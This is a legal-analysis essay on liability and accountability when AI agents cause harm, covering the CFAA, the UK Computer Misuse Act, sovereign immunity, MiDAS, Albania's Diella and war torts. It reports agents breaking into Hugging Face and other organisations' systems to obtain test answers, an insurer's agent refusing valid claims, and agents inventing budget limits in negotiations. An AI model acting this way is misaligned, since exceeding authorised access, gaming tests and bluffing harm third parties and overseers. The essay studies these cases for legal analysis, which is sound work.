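OpenAI's agents did what the basic offense in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) describes when they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. But nobody at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the company did not connect its agents to the break-in until more than a week later. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today."

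Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see more room for a case. They argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that OpenAI may have been reckless because it switched off safeguards, told very capable models to exploit software flaws, and left them one link to the outside world. They cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across the early internet in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to do any damage.

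The comparison is weaker than it looks because Morris wrote the program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried, inadequately, to keep its agents out of them. The lawyers' other example, a lawsuit over a Porsche software update that caused unintended damage, has the same problem, since Porsche meant to send the update. Recklessness about damage cannot make up for the lack of intent to gain access. Victims who sue under the CFAA also face this difficulty, because they have to show that somebody violated the statute.

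A federal appeals court came close to the question in early August 2026, in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser lets people send an agent to shop for them. As Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains, the court held that under the CFAA it is a person who accesses the computer, not the agent. A company therefore can't treat the agent as the hacker, but someone must still work out which person is. That is harder with OpenAI's agents, because nobody asked them for anything from Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's users had asked for something from Amazon.

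Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes cases by what the user told the agent to do. A user who tells an agent to break into a computer system is guilty in the ordinary way, with the agent treated as a tool. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may ask how foreseeable the break-in was. Intent is hardest to prove when the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have expected.

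The law firm also points to willful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine might apply to a claims director who cancels the monthly sample after hearing from a nurse that the agent's refusals look wrong, but probably not to one who never thought of asking for a sample.

Prosecutors have shown little interest in testing any of this on AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to break into computers. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, but OpenAI would not fit that description.

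On September 29, a private group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group wants an injunction to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's law also requires knowing access, so the case may depend on the same question.

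### Replacing "AI agent" with "employee"

The day after that suit, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face attack. Ohm said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the attack, the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

If employees had done what the agents did, and done it for the company's benefit, prosecutors could have charged both the employees and OpenAI. By using agents, OpenAI reduced its exposure to criminal law, a result that Ayres and Balkin's objective standards should prevent.

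Substituting an employee for the agent gives a different answer for Anthropic. Techdirt explains that in some of its tests, Anthropic had told its models that everything around them was a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. An employee given those instructions would have had a good defense, because they would have had no reason to think the access was unauthorized. The agents still broke into three organizations' systems, and people at Anthropic were responsible for the configuration. Asking what an employee in the agent's position would have known can miss a mistake made by the people who put the agent there.

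Ohm thinks that existing laws on negligence, product liability and unfair business practices may apply to OpenAI, but that new legislation would be clearer. According to Liu, Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would then not have to prove what anybody knew, but even careful deployers would have to pay damages. The proposal might not help Hugging Face, and it would help the insurer's patient only if an illness that worsens without treatment counts as a physical injury.

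Congress could make it a crime to release an agent while recklessly ignoring the risk that it will break into someone else's system. Prosecutors would need to prove only that people at the company knew of a serious risk when they started the agent and went ahead anyway. That would close most of the gap in criminal liability. But developers test their models' hacking skills to find out how dangerous the models are, and the threat of prosecution might make them run fewer tests or hide the results. Security researchers have long worked under a hacking law that they consider too broad.

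Strict criminal liability would be even simpler but much less fair. It could make a small business owner a criminal because their coding agent did something nobody had seen before. The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, used the hearing to promote a bill on companies' liability for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced legislation to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Whether that legislation would be fair depends on the mental state it requires of operators. In December, House Democrats were calling for new rules while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*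 (2026).

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. An operator whose agent breaks into a system without being told to has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

Section 3 says that doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", which could well describe starting an agent. It also covers people who are reckless about whether an unauthorized act will impair a computer. But the law firm HSF Kramer points out that the person must know about the unauthorized act and can be reckless only about the harm that follows, so section 3 has the same weakness as the American provision on reckless damage.

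In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious harm online should be an offense. Recklessness seems the better standard, because a negligence offense, though easier to prove, could send an engineer to prison for a configuration error like Anthropic's. HSF Kramer expects civil claims to be more straightforward, because a court can examine how the company designed the test and what safeguards it used. The firm considers it an open question whether a company would be vicariously liable for an agent as it would be for an employee who "goes rogue".

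### Why a company may have no guilty mind

A company has no mind of its own, so criminal law attributes its employees' state of mind to it. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose manager had given sugar shippers illegal rebates. Under the federal rule that grew out of that case, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A narrower approach counts only the intentions of senior officials.

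Both approaches first need a guilty person, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency*. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The only person charged was the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Courts can sometimes treat a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them. In a 1987 case, the court let the jury apply this approach to Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals. The approach might matter for OpenAI, where one team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission and others knew that the company had switched off safeguards. But it would show only that the company knew about a risk. Courts are much more reluctant to find that a company intended something when none of its employees did.

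At the insurer, the claims director knew about the budget and other staff knew that the policy covered infusions, but only the agent had read that this patient's doctor had ordered them. Combining the employees' knowledge would still leave out the doctor's order. The obvious remedy is to count what the agent had read as part of what the insurer knew.

### Five reasons to treat an agent's act as intentional

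Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat an agent's act as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the agent has a mind, and then attribute the act to the people or company behind the agent. They argue that intent in law has never been simply a matter of what was in somebody's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell a farm later said it was a joke, but the court enforced the sale because the other side had reasonably taken it seriously.

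They suggest that courts consider five factors: how much the agent decides for itself, whether it keeps pursuing a goal when something gets in the way, whether its design leads people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain what it did, and how risky the setting is. The insurer's agent would do badly on nearly all of them. It chose which claims to refuse, kept refusing as the budget ran down, and sent ill people letters that read like a medical review. A court could reasonably conclude that the refusal was intentional and that the insurer had acted in bad faith.

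The factors are an odd mixture. An agent does not become more purposeful because nobody can explain it, or because it works in a hospital. Those are quite good reasons for being strict with the deployer, since a company that is worse off when it can't explain its agent will probably keep better records. But Gervais and Nay don't say how much each factor should count, and they accept that the same agent might count as acting intentionally in tort law but not in criminal law. Their approach could close the gap in the patient's case without a new statute, but it would make the result hard for either side to predict.

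For crimes, Gervais and Nay would not attribute an agent's supposed intent to anyone, because punishment requires someone who deserves blame. They would ask whether people consciously ignored a serious risk when they decided to deploy the agent. Legislatures could also punish reckless deployment before any harm occurs, as many already do for other dangerous conduct, but a broad law could deter useful work. Gervais and Nay want criminal law to remain a last resort.

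Two experiments tested whether agents behave in ways that courts usually treat as signs of intent. In 50 trials, an agent had to set up a server while researchers introduced missing files, permission errors and other obstacles. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software license, agents made up budget limits and cost constraints. Gervais and Nay argue that such results make it harder for deployers to plead ignorance. Two tasks are limited evidence about agents in general, but a company that tells an agent to negotiate the best price would struggle to claim that it never imagined the agent might bluff.

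### Reading blame from how the agent works

Mukherjee and Chang also want courts to study the agent's behavior, but as evidence about the people who built and used it. Their approach, Operational Agency, uses three features of an AI system as stand-ins for what a court would look for in a person. How strongly the system pursues a goal stands in for intent, how well it predicts the results of its actions for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. A court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

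The agents' safety features were weak because OpenAI had switched some of them off. That is good evidence against OpenAI, since people made that decision. The agents also pursued their goal for days and correctly guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers, but this mostly shows that they were capable. A company with excellent safeguards might use equally determined agents, and their determination would not show that anybody there wanted a break-in.

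Operational Agency is therefore more useful for proving recklessness or negligence than for proving intent. In the case of the insurer's budget instruction, an investigator might find that the agent predicted more refusals and that the insurer gave it no way to send doubtful cases to a doctor. The investigator would then know a lot about how carefully the insurer set up the agent, but might learn more from emails about whether the claims director wanted valid claims refused.

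Neither method requires a new law, but both make an agent's records more dangerous to its deployer, so a company might save less of what its agents write. As a partial answer, Gervais and Nay would let courts assume the worst when a company that controlled an agent cannot reconstruct what the agent did. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, along with the risks they considered and who approved it, because such a record can be a good defense against a charge of recklessness. The record would also show investigators who approved the decision.

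### After the first incident

Negligence doesn't require intent or knowledge, but the harm must have been foreseeable. The victim usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. That makes "nobody predicted this" a weak excuse, though it may sometimes work the first time a kind of harm occurs.

Claiming ignorance should work less well with each break-in after the first. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first organization whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they were capable of it. By late September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed break-ins by their own agents, and Mills reports that OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian government health website. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies using advanced agents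 will have to show that they took reasonable precautions.

Repeated break-ins are much better evidence that a company was reckless than that it acted knowingly, especially if it changed nothing after the first. Kajunju thinks another break-in would be "knowing", which would satisfy some criminal laws as well, but this is doubtful. If one test in 10,000 ends in a break-in, a company that runs 50,000 tests can expect about five. Similarly, a company that builds enough skyscrapers can expect some of its workers to die, and prosecutors do not normally call those deaths knowing killings.

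How broadly a court describes the warning also matters. The attack on Hugging Face warned every AI developer that a model with its safeguards off might escape from a test, but it gave a health insurer little warning about refused infusions. Li and colleagues' benchmark, in which an agent altered patients' lab values to meet a quota, is a closer warning, and a few successful appeals against the insurer's own agent would be closer still. But other companies learn only from incidents that become public, and at the September hearing Senator Andy Kim worried that many never do. If an insurer settles quietly with its first victim, its rivals can still say that they had no warning.

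Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared an AI company to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The owner didn't intend the attack but knew it could happen. Nelson was describing something like negligence, but the law on tigers is stricter. In most American states, the owner of a wild animal must pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. Under the traditional rule for dogs, the owner becomes strictly liable only after learning the dog is dangerous.

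Lawmakers could apply either rule to agents. Under the dog rule, a deployer would be strictly liable once it knew that its agent had done something similar before, so the first victim would still have to prove carelessness. Under the tiger rule, the deployer would be strictly liable to the first victim too, whether or not it could have foreseen the harm. That would be harsh for an agent that only books meeting rooms, so someone would have to decide which agents are dangerous enough for the tiger rule.

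### When several companies' agents cause a harm together

Even the tiger rule requires the victim to show whose tiger it was. This can be impossible when agents from several organizations contribute to a harm. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 doses of an infusion drug each month. Ten hospitals usually take 90 doses each, and small clinics take the other 100. One month, rumors of a shortage spread, and every hospital's purchasing agent orders 100 doses instead of 90. The hospitals get the entire supply, and 100 clinic patients go without.

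Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If one hospital's agent had ordered the usual 90 doses, ten of the 100 patients would have received the drug. A patient who sues that hospital can therefore show only a 10% chance that its order deprived them of the drug, and a civil claim normally requires more than 50%. The patient's claims against each of the other nine hospitals fail for the same reason, although the ten together certainly caused the shortage.

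Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, who could not prove which of them had fired the shot that hit his eye. California's highest court held both liable unless one could show that the other had done it. In 1980 the same court let women harmed by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. If a court divided liability like this among the hospitals, each would pay a tenth of every patient's loss. Each hospital's total would be about right, since its extra order took the drug from ten patients.

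But the hunters had been careless, whereas a hospital that orders ten extra doses during a rumored shortage may be acting sensibly. Under strict liability, the patients would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation. A recklessness standard would make their task harder. They would need a rule that combined strict liability with payment in proportion to each hospital's contribution. That rule would make hospitals pay for reasonable decisions and might discourage them from keeping enough of the drug for their own patients.

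Pricing algorithms raise a similar problem. Mukherjee and Chang cite experiments in which such algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with one another. American price-fixing law generally requires an agreement, and each seller could truthfully deny making one. Congress could ban the high prices themselves, but it would be hard to exempt a shop that simply checks a rival's prices before setting its own.

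Mukherjee and Chang's graph might at least show who gave each agent its goal and how the agents responded to one another. To draw the graph for the missing doses, a clinic patient's lawyer would need records from ten hospitals and a supplier, none of which has a contract with the patient.

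## Whether governments can be made to answer for their agents

If the ten hospitals belonged to the federal government, the patient could have all those records and still lose the case. Sovereign immunity protects governments from lawsuits they have not agreed to. They agree to many lawsuits by statute, but with exceptions that cover much of what a public body does when it deploys an AI agent. The argument that deployers already answer in court is therefore weaker for governments than for firms.

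Damages also put less pressure on a government than on a company, whose owners are left with less money when it pays. A public body pays with taxes, as Australia did after Robodebt, and the officials who chose the software usually lose nothing.

### When a benefits agent stops the wrong payments

Suppose a federal agency pays a disability benefit of $1,400 a month. It gives an AI agent access to bank records, tells it to reduce wrongful payments, and lets it stop a benefit without a caseworker's approval. The agent mistakes an insurance payout for wages and cuts off a recipient who still qualifies. An appeal restores the benefit five months later, with $7,000 in back payments, but by then the recipient has lost their apartment.

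To get compensation for the eviction, the recipient would probably start with the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the United States for harm that government employees negligently caused while doing their job, if a private person would be liable for the same act. An AI agent is not an employee, so the recipient, like the insurer's patient with the lost medical report, would have to trace the harm to a careless person.

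Finding that person may not be enough, because the Act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if officials abused their discretion. Courts first ask whether the official had a choice, which is not the case if a statute or regulation required a specific action. If so, they ask whether the choice was the kind that involves weighing social, economic or political policy. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine go ahead with their suit. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the rules required, which officials had no discretion to do.

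The decision to use a benefits agent would almost certainly count as discretionary. The decision to have caseworkers check one case in a hundred instead of one in ten probably would too, since it weighs accuracy against cost. The recipient would have a better chance if a regulation required a caseworker to confirm a person's wages before stopping a benefit, and no caseworker had done so. An agency can therefore protect itself by keeping its own rules vague. How a court would treat the agent's misreading of the insurance payout is less clear. The government could argue that the error was part of a discretionary program, and the recipient could reply that confusing a payout with wages has nothing to do with policy.

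The remedies that look most promising against companies are mostly unavailable against the federal government. The Act does not allow punitive damages, and the Supreme Court held in 1972, in a case about damage from a military plane's sonic boom, that the Act does not allow strict liability either. If a state's courts made deployers strictly liable for harm caused by their AI agents, as owners are for harm caused by their tigers, that rule would bind private deployers there but not the federal government.

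Courts can also read the Act's other exceptions broadly. In *USPS v. Konan*, a Texas landlord said postal workers had deliberately refused to deliver mail to her properties. The Act bars claims over the "loss, miscarriage, or negligent transmission" of mail, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that this covers mail that workers withhold on purpose. The exception doesn't apply to benefits, but the case shows that the government may be immune even when its workers' misconduct is deliberate.

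### Suing the official instead

The recipient might instead sue the official who approved the agent. This rarely works against federal officials. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), three people who had lost disability benefits and later won them back sued the officials responsible, seeking damages for the hardship in between. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had set up an elaborate appeals process that did not include such damages. On that reasoning, the recipient would keep the $7,000 but get nothing for the apartment.

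State officials are easier to sue, under a civil rights law from 1871. But they can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. In 1970 the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, so an official who let an agent stop them without one would have trouble claiming immunity. For disability benefits, the court decided in 1976 that a hearing afterwards is usually enough. But no court has clearly established a right to have a person read the file.

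The official could also argue that the agent chose whom to cut off. Supervisors in these lawsuits are liable only for their own misconduct, not their subordinates', so this argument could work better for an official than a similar one did for Air Canada.

Mike Fox, a lawyer quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026), describes the two immunities as "a double lock on the doors of justice", since sovereign immunity protects the agency and qualified immunity protects the official. Fox adds that a claimant needs an earlier case to win, but there will never be one if courts keep granting immunity to officials who violate the Constitution in new ways. AI agents are likely to create many new kinds of violation. Fox overstates the problem, though, because both immunities mainly block claims for money. A recipient who wants the payments restored, or wants the agency to stop using the agent,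 has other options.

### Michigan's MiDAS and *Cahoo v. SAS*

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency gave a software system called MiDAS the power to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures did not match. People had about ten days to reply, but many never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. If someone did not reply, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud, and the state could demand the benefits back, plus 12% interest and a penalty of four times the benefits. The state collected some of this money by taking people's tax refunds and part of their wages.

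The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without any human involvement, and found that 85% were wrong. An earlier review of about 22,000 of them had found that 93% were wrong. Among another 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. Having a person involved roughly halved the error rate, but 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud accusations.

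MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) calls it a "decade-old" fiasco that critics recycle too often, and wants researchers to study a wider range of government tools instead. That criticism is fair when MiDAS is used to estimate how often today's systems make mistakes, but the case can still help show who pays when a government lets software accuse people.

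In *Cahoo v. SAS*, five claimants sued in federal court, where the Constitution protects the state itself from having to pay damages. They therefore sued several agency officials and three companies that had worked on MiDAS, including SAS. In 2019 an appeals court refused to give the officials qualified immunity against the claim that they had taken people's money without due process, because the right to notice and a chance to respond was clearly established, even though nobody had applied it to software like this before. But the court was considering only allegations. To win, the claimants still had to prove what each official had personally done, which is difficult when a program made the accusations.

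By 2017 the agency had refunded claimants about $21 million that it should not have collected. Other claimants sued in Michigan's own courts, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled, four to three, that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their rights under its constitution. If one justice in the majority had voted the other way, those claimants would probably have received no damages. A few months after the ruling, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after the agency had stopped using MiDAS alone to decide fraud cases.

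### Judges who sign what an AI wrote

Judges have stronger protection than other officials. They are absolutely immune from damages for judicial acts, however bad, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who was told she was having her appendix out. The Supreme Court held in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that the daughter could not sue the judge. Officials who decide cases inside government agencies have similar immunity.

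If a hearing officer signs an AI agent's ruling without reading it, the benefits recipient can appeal but probably cannot sue the officer, because signing a ruling is clearly a judicial act and judicial immunity covers it. The outcome is less certain if the agency lets the agent issue rulings in the agent's own name. The immunity exists to let people judge without fear of lawsuits, and that reason does not apply to an AI agent.

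Officials who are immune from damages sometimes still explain their mistakes. In October 2025 two federal judges told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI tools to draft orders containing serious errors. Both judges had already withdrawn the orders, and their letters explained how the drafts had got through and what they had changed. Neither judge had to pay damages, but the public learned more from them than it did from Air Canada. However, lawyers in both cases had spotted the errors first, and someone without a lawyer might not have.

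### What a court can do without awarding damages

People who think governments are answerable enough usually point to administrative law, which lets courts cancel an unlawful decision without awarding damages. Congress has waived the federal government's immunity for most lawsuits of this kind. A court can set aside an arbitrary decision, and an agency that ignores important evidence or cannot explain its decision is likely to lose.

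The agency also has to defend the reasons it gave at the time. If the agent told the recipient that the benefit stopped because of unreported wages, the agency's lawyers cannot argue in court that the recipient had failed to send in a form. Courts also occasionally reject an agency's stated reason as false. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the government's explanation did not match its own records. An agent could therefore cause an agency serious trouble if its letters leave out what influenced it. In this respect the law is stricter with governments than with firms, which can usually resolve a claim by paying.

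Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* describes further grounds for cancelling decisions. A decision is void if the official authorized to make it has in effect handed that authority to a machine, unless legislation allows this. Officials with discretion must also consider each case on its merits instead of binding themselves to a fixed policy. A caseworker who approves everything the benefits agent recommends might break both rules.

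The article proposes relaxing these rules. It argues that humans tend to treat similar people differently, while machines tend to overlook differences between people, and that machines may at some point do so much better that human intervention makes public services worse. Courts would then focus less on whether an official had surrendered their judgment and more on whether the agency had tested the system, disclosed commercial interests and assessed who might be harmed. That would be a reasonable way to examine a system as a whole, but it would not help the recipient much, because an agent can pass every test and still mistake one insurance payout for wages.

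A lawsuit can stop a whole program. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawyers for Dobbs and others got the state to explain how the algorithm worked, which revealed mistakes, including in how it handled cerebral palsy. In 2018 a judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not properly consulted the public.

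Engstrom is less optimistic about administrative law in general. Much of it offers only shallow review, and correcting one person's benefits does little to fix the system that got them wrong. American courts also mostly refuse to review decisions about whom to investigate, a job that agencies increasingly give to software. Engstrom points out that much of the secrecy around government software comes from law, not technology, and that lawmakers intended it. But Engstrom is wary of simply adding more review, because it can make a cautious government even slower, and well-funded groups tend to exploit it more than poor people do. Engstrom expects people to hold governments to account by suing under existing laws rather than new AI laws, and wants courts to adapt the existing ones.

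Even after a complete victory in court, the recipient has still lost the apartment. The court also normally sends the case back to the agency after cancelling its decision, and the agency can refuse again with a better explanation.

### What voters can do

Unlike companies, governments also answer to voters. Few company boards have resigned over a computer system, but the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authorities, partly using an automated system, had wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud.

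But an election was already due two months later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first, and he stayed in office until 2024. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and most of them will never have their benefits stopped. They are also much better at punishing a scandal than at uncovering one. It took journalists, members of parliament and the families' lawyers years to establish what the Dutch tax authorities had done.

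### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

Albania seemed to go further than any other government in putting an AI system in charge. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named a cabinet that included Diella, an AI "minister" meant to oversee all public procurement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Diella had begun as a chatbot for public services. Albania's state IT agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (2026).

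If Diella had really been a minister, Albania would have had a minister whom nobody could question, dismiss in disgrace or prosecute. Human ministers there can be prosecuted. In a case about the deputy prime minister, reported in its *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026), the Constitutional Court of Albania ruled that a minister's immunity protects the job and does not exempt the minister from criminal law.

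However, Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the president's decrees formally made Rama directly responsible for Diella. *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* recounts that Rama relied on this when Diella addressed parliament using some of the prime minister's speaking time. He said the decree made Diella part of the prime minister's responsibilities. Diella then told members that being called unconstitutional had hurt it.

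Diella appears to decide very little. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI in four tasks: helping to draft tender documents, supporting electronic auctions and purchasing systems, pausing and restarting tenders when somebody complains, and monitoring contracts. Choosing the winner is not among them. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understands that the IT agency will buy a different system for procurement, and describes the announcement of Diella as close to public relations. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government news release, the economy minister hoped to introduce AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. There seems to be no public record of Diella awarding a contract.

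Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or law. On October 8, 2026, a majority of the court rejected the request. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the court said that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible and accountable for them.

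The court found that it had no power to review the decrees, so it did not rule on whether they were constitutional. It reasoned that the decrees were not general rules, that the members of parliament were not a party to any conflict between branches of government, and that Diella was not an office-holder whose appointment it could check. The full reasoning followed on November 9. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes it as describing Diella as a program with no legal capacity of its own, and as neither a minister nor a ministry. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions.

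The ruling makes it very hard for an Albanian official to say that Diella is responsible for a decision, but it does not settle who is. Rama has political responsibility, but a company that lost a contract because of an AI system's mistake would need to know whether to complain about the body that ran the tender, the IT agency or the supplier. Brojka found that the 2024 amendments do not specify which institution would be liable if the system went wrong, and the IT agency had not replied to her questions.

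The Albanian government's case for using AI in procurement rests on the country's serious problem with corruption. Brojka cites figures showing that prosecutors have charged 30 former senior officials and won convictions against ten. A program does not take bribes. A procurement expert interviewed for the paper also thought AI could make it harder for outsiders to influence how officials evaluate bids, partly by replacing vague grades such as "sufficient" with numbers.

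Brojka replies that a system trained on corrupt awards would learn to favor the same companies and make the results look legitimate. The people who choose the system's criteria and control access to it can also still take bribes. A year after Diella's appointment, the agency that developed it was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports.

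By November 2026, when presenting a new centralized purchasing body, Rama was making the more modest argument that technology would support every step of procurement while people continued to make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella, and calls Gjoni an assistant, not a minister. If people make the decisions, the public can hold them to account, but little would remain of the incorruptible machine that Rama promised in 2025.

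### Autonomous weapons and "war torts"

Immunity matters most when governments use force. Suppose an autonomous drone misidentifies a bus full of civilians as a troop carrier and attacks it. A war crime generally requires that somebody acted willfully, and perhaps nobody did. The commander reasonably expected the drone to recognize a bus, and the engineers had tested it on thousands of buses.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out in 2016 that a state can still be responsible in such a case. International law treats what a country's armed forces do as the country's own act, usually whatever any individual intended. Crootof therefore proposed "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war for which a state would have to pay even if no person had committed a crime. This resembles strict liability for companies and has the same weakness, since the state could pay without explaining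 why its drone attacked a bus.

Governments already make payments like this when people are at fault. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A military review found mistakes but no violation of the law. Nobody was punished, and the Pentagon offered the family money. The review did at least explain the strike, though only after reporters had shown that the first official account was wrong.

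The harder problem for war torts is finding a court. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. Victims cannot easily sue at home either, because states are generally immune in one another's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. States would have to agree to a court or claims commission that could hear war tort cases, and the states with the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to agree.

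## Whether lost answerability weakens human influence

A state that fights with autonomous drones needs fewer soldiers, and it loses whatever restraint came from soldiers who might refuse an order. More broadly, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence over economies, states and cultures without any AI system seizing power, because those institutions would no longer need people to run them. Organizations that disown what their agents do might make this worse, depending on how much of people's influence comes from being able to make somebody answer for what organizations do.

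### Being needed as a source of influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep large institutions working for them. People do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because institutions depend on their work. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Companies grow, ship and brew coffee because customers have wages to spend on it. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labor. If AI does most of the work, people will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

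Cultures have also depended on people. A belief that ruined most of the people who held it tended to disappear with them, but such a belief might survive if AI systems could spread it without human believers.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies to governments that live on oil revenue, which don't need their citizens' taxes and so can give them less attention. A government that relies on human security forces cannot treat them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, and members of those forces can refuse particular orders. Automated police and soldiers would weaken both restraints.

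Nobody has to intend any of this. A company that keeps close human oversight of its agents may lose business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies can also backfire. If a government supported everyone who had lost their wages, people would depend more on a government that needed them less. In the worst case, people would be unable to afford land or food and would have no way to change this. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Their argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, since no economy or state has yet stopped needing people.

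### Two meanings of accountability

Only a short passage of the paper concerns answerability in Bovens's sense. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people can question human officials and hold them accountable, whereas AI decisions may be too complex for people to review, or reviewable only with the help of more AI. Oversight boards might survive with little control. Elsewhere in the paper, "democratic accountability" mostly refers to governments' need for their citizens' taxes. The paper does not discuss organizations that blame their AI agents, or what happens to complaints.

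A government can answer to people without depending on them. One funded by AI companies might fully explain every refused benefit to people who had no way to make it change anything. People can also influence a government that has not answered to them. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government extended the poll tax, a flat-rate local tax, from Scotland to England and Wales. Millions of people did not pay. Thatcher resigned that November, partly because of the tax, and the next government replaced it. The government needed the protesters' money, so they could influence it without an official having to justify the tax to them.

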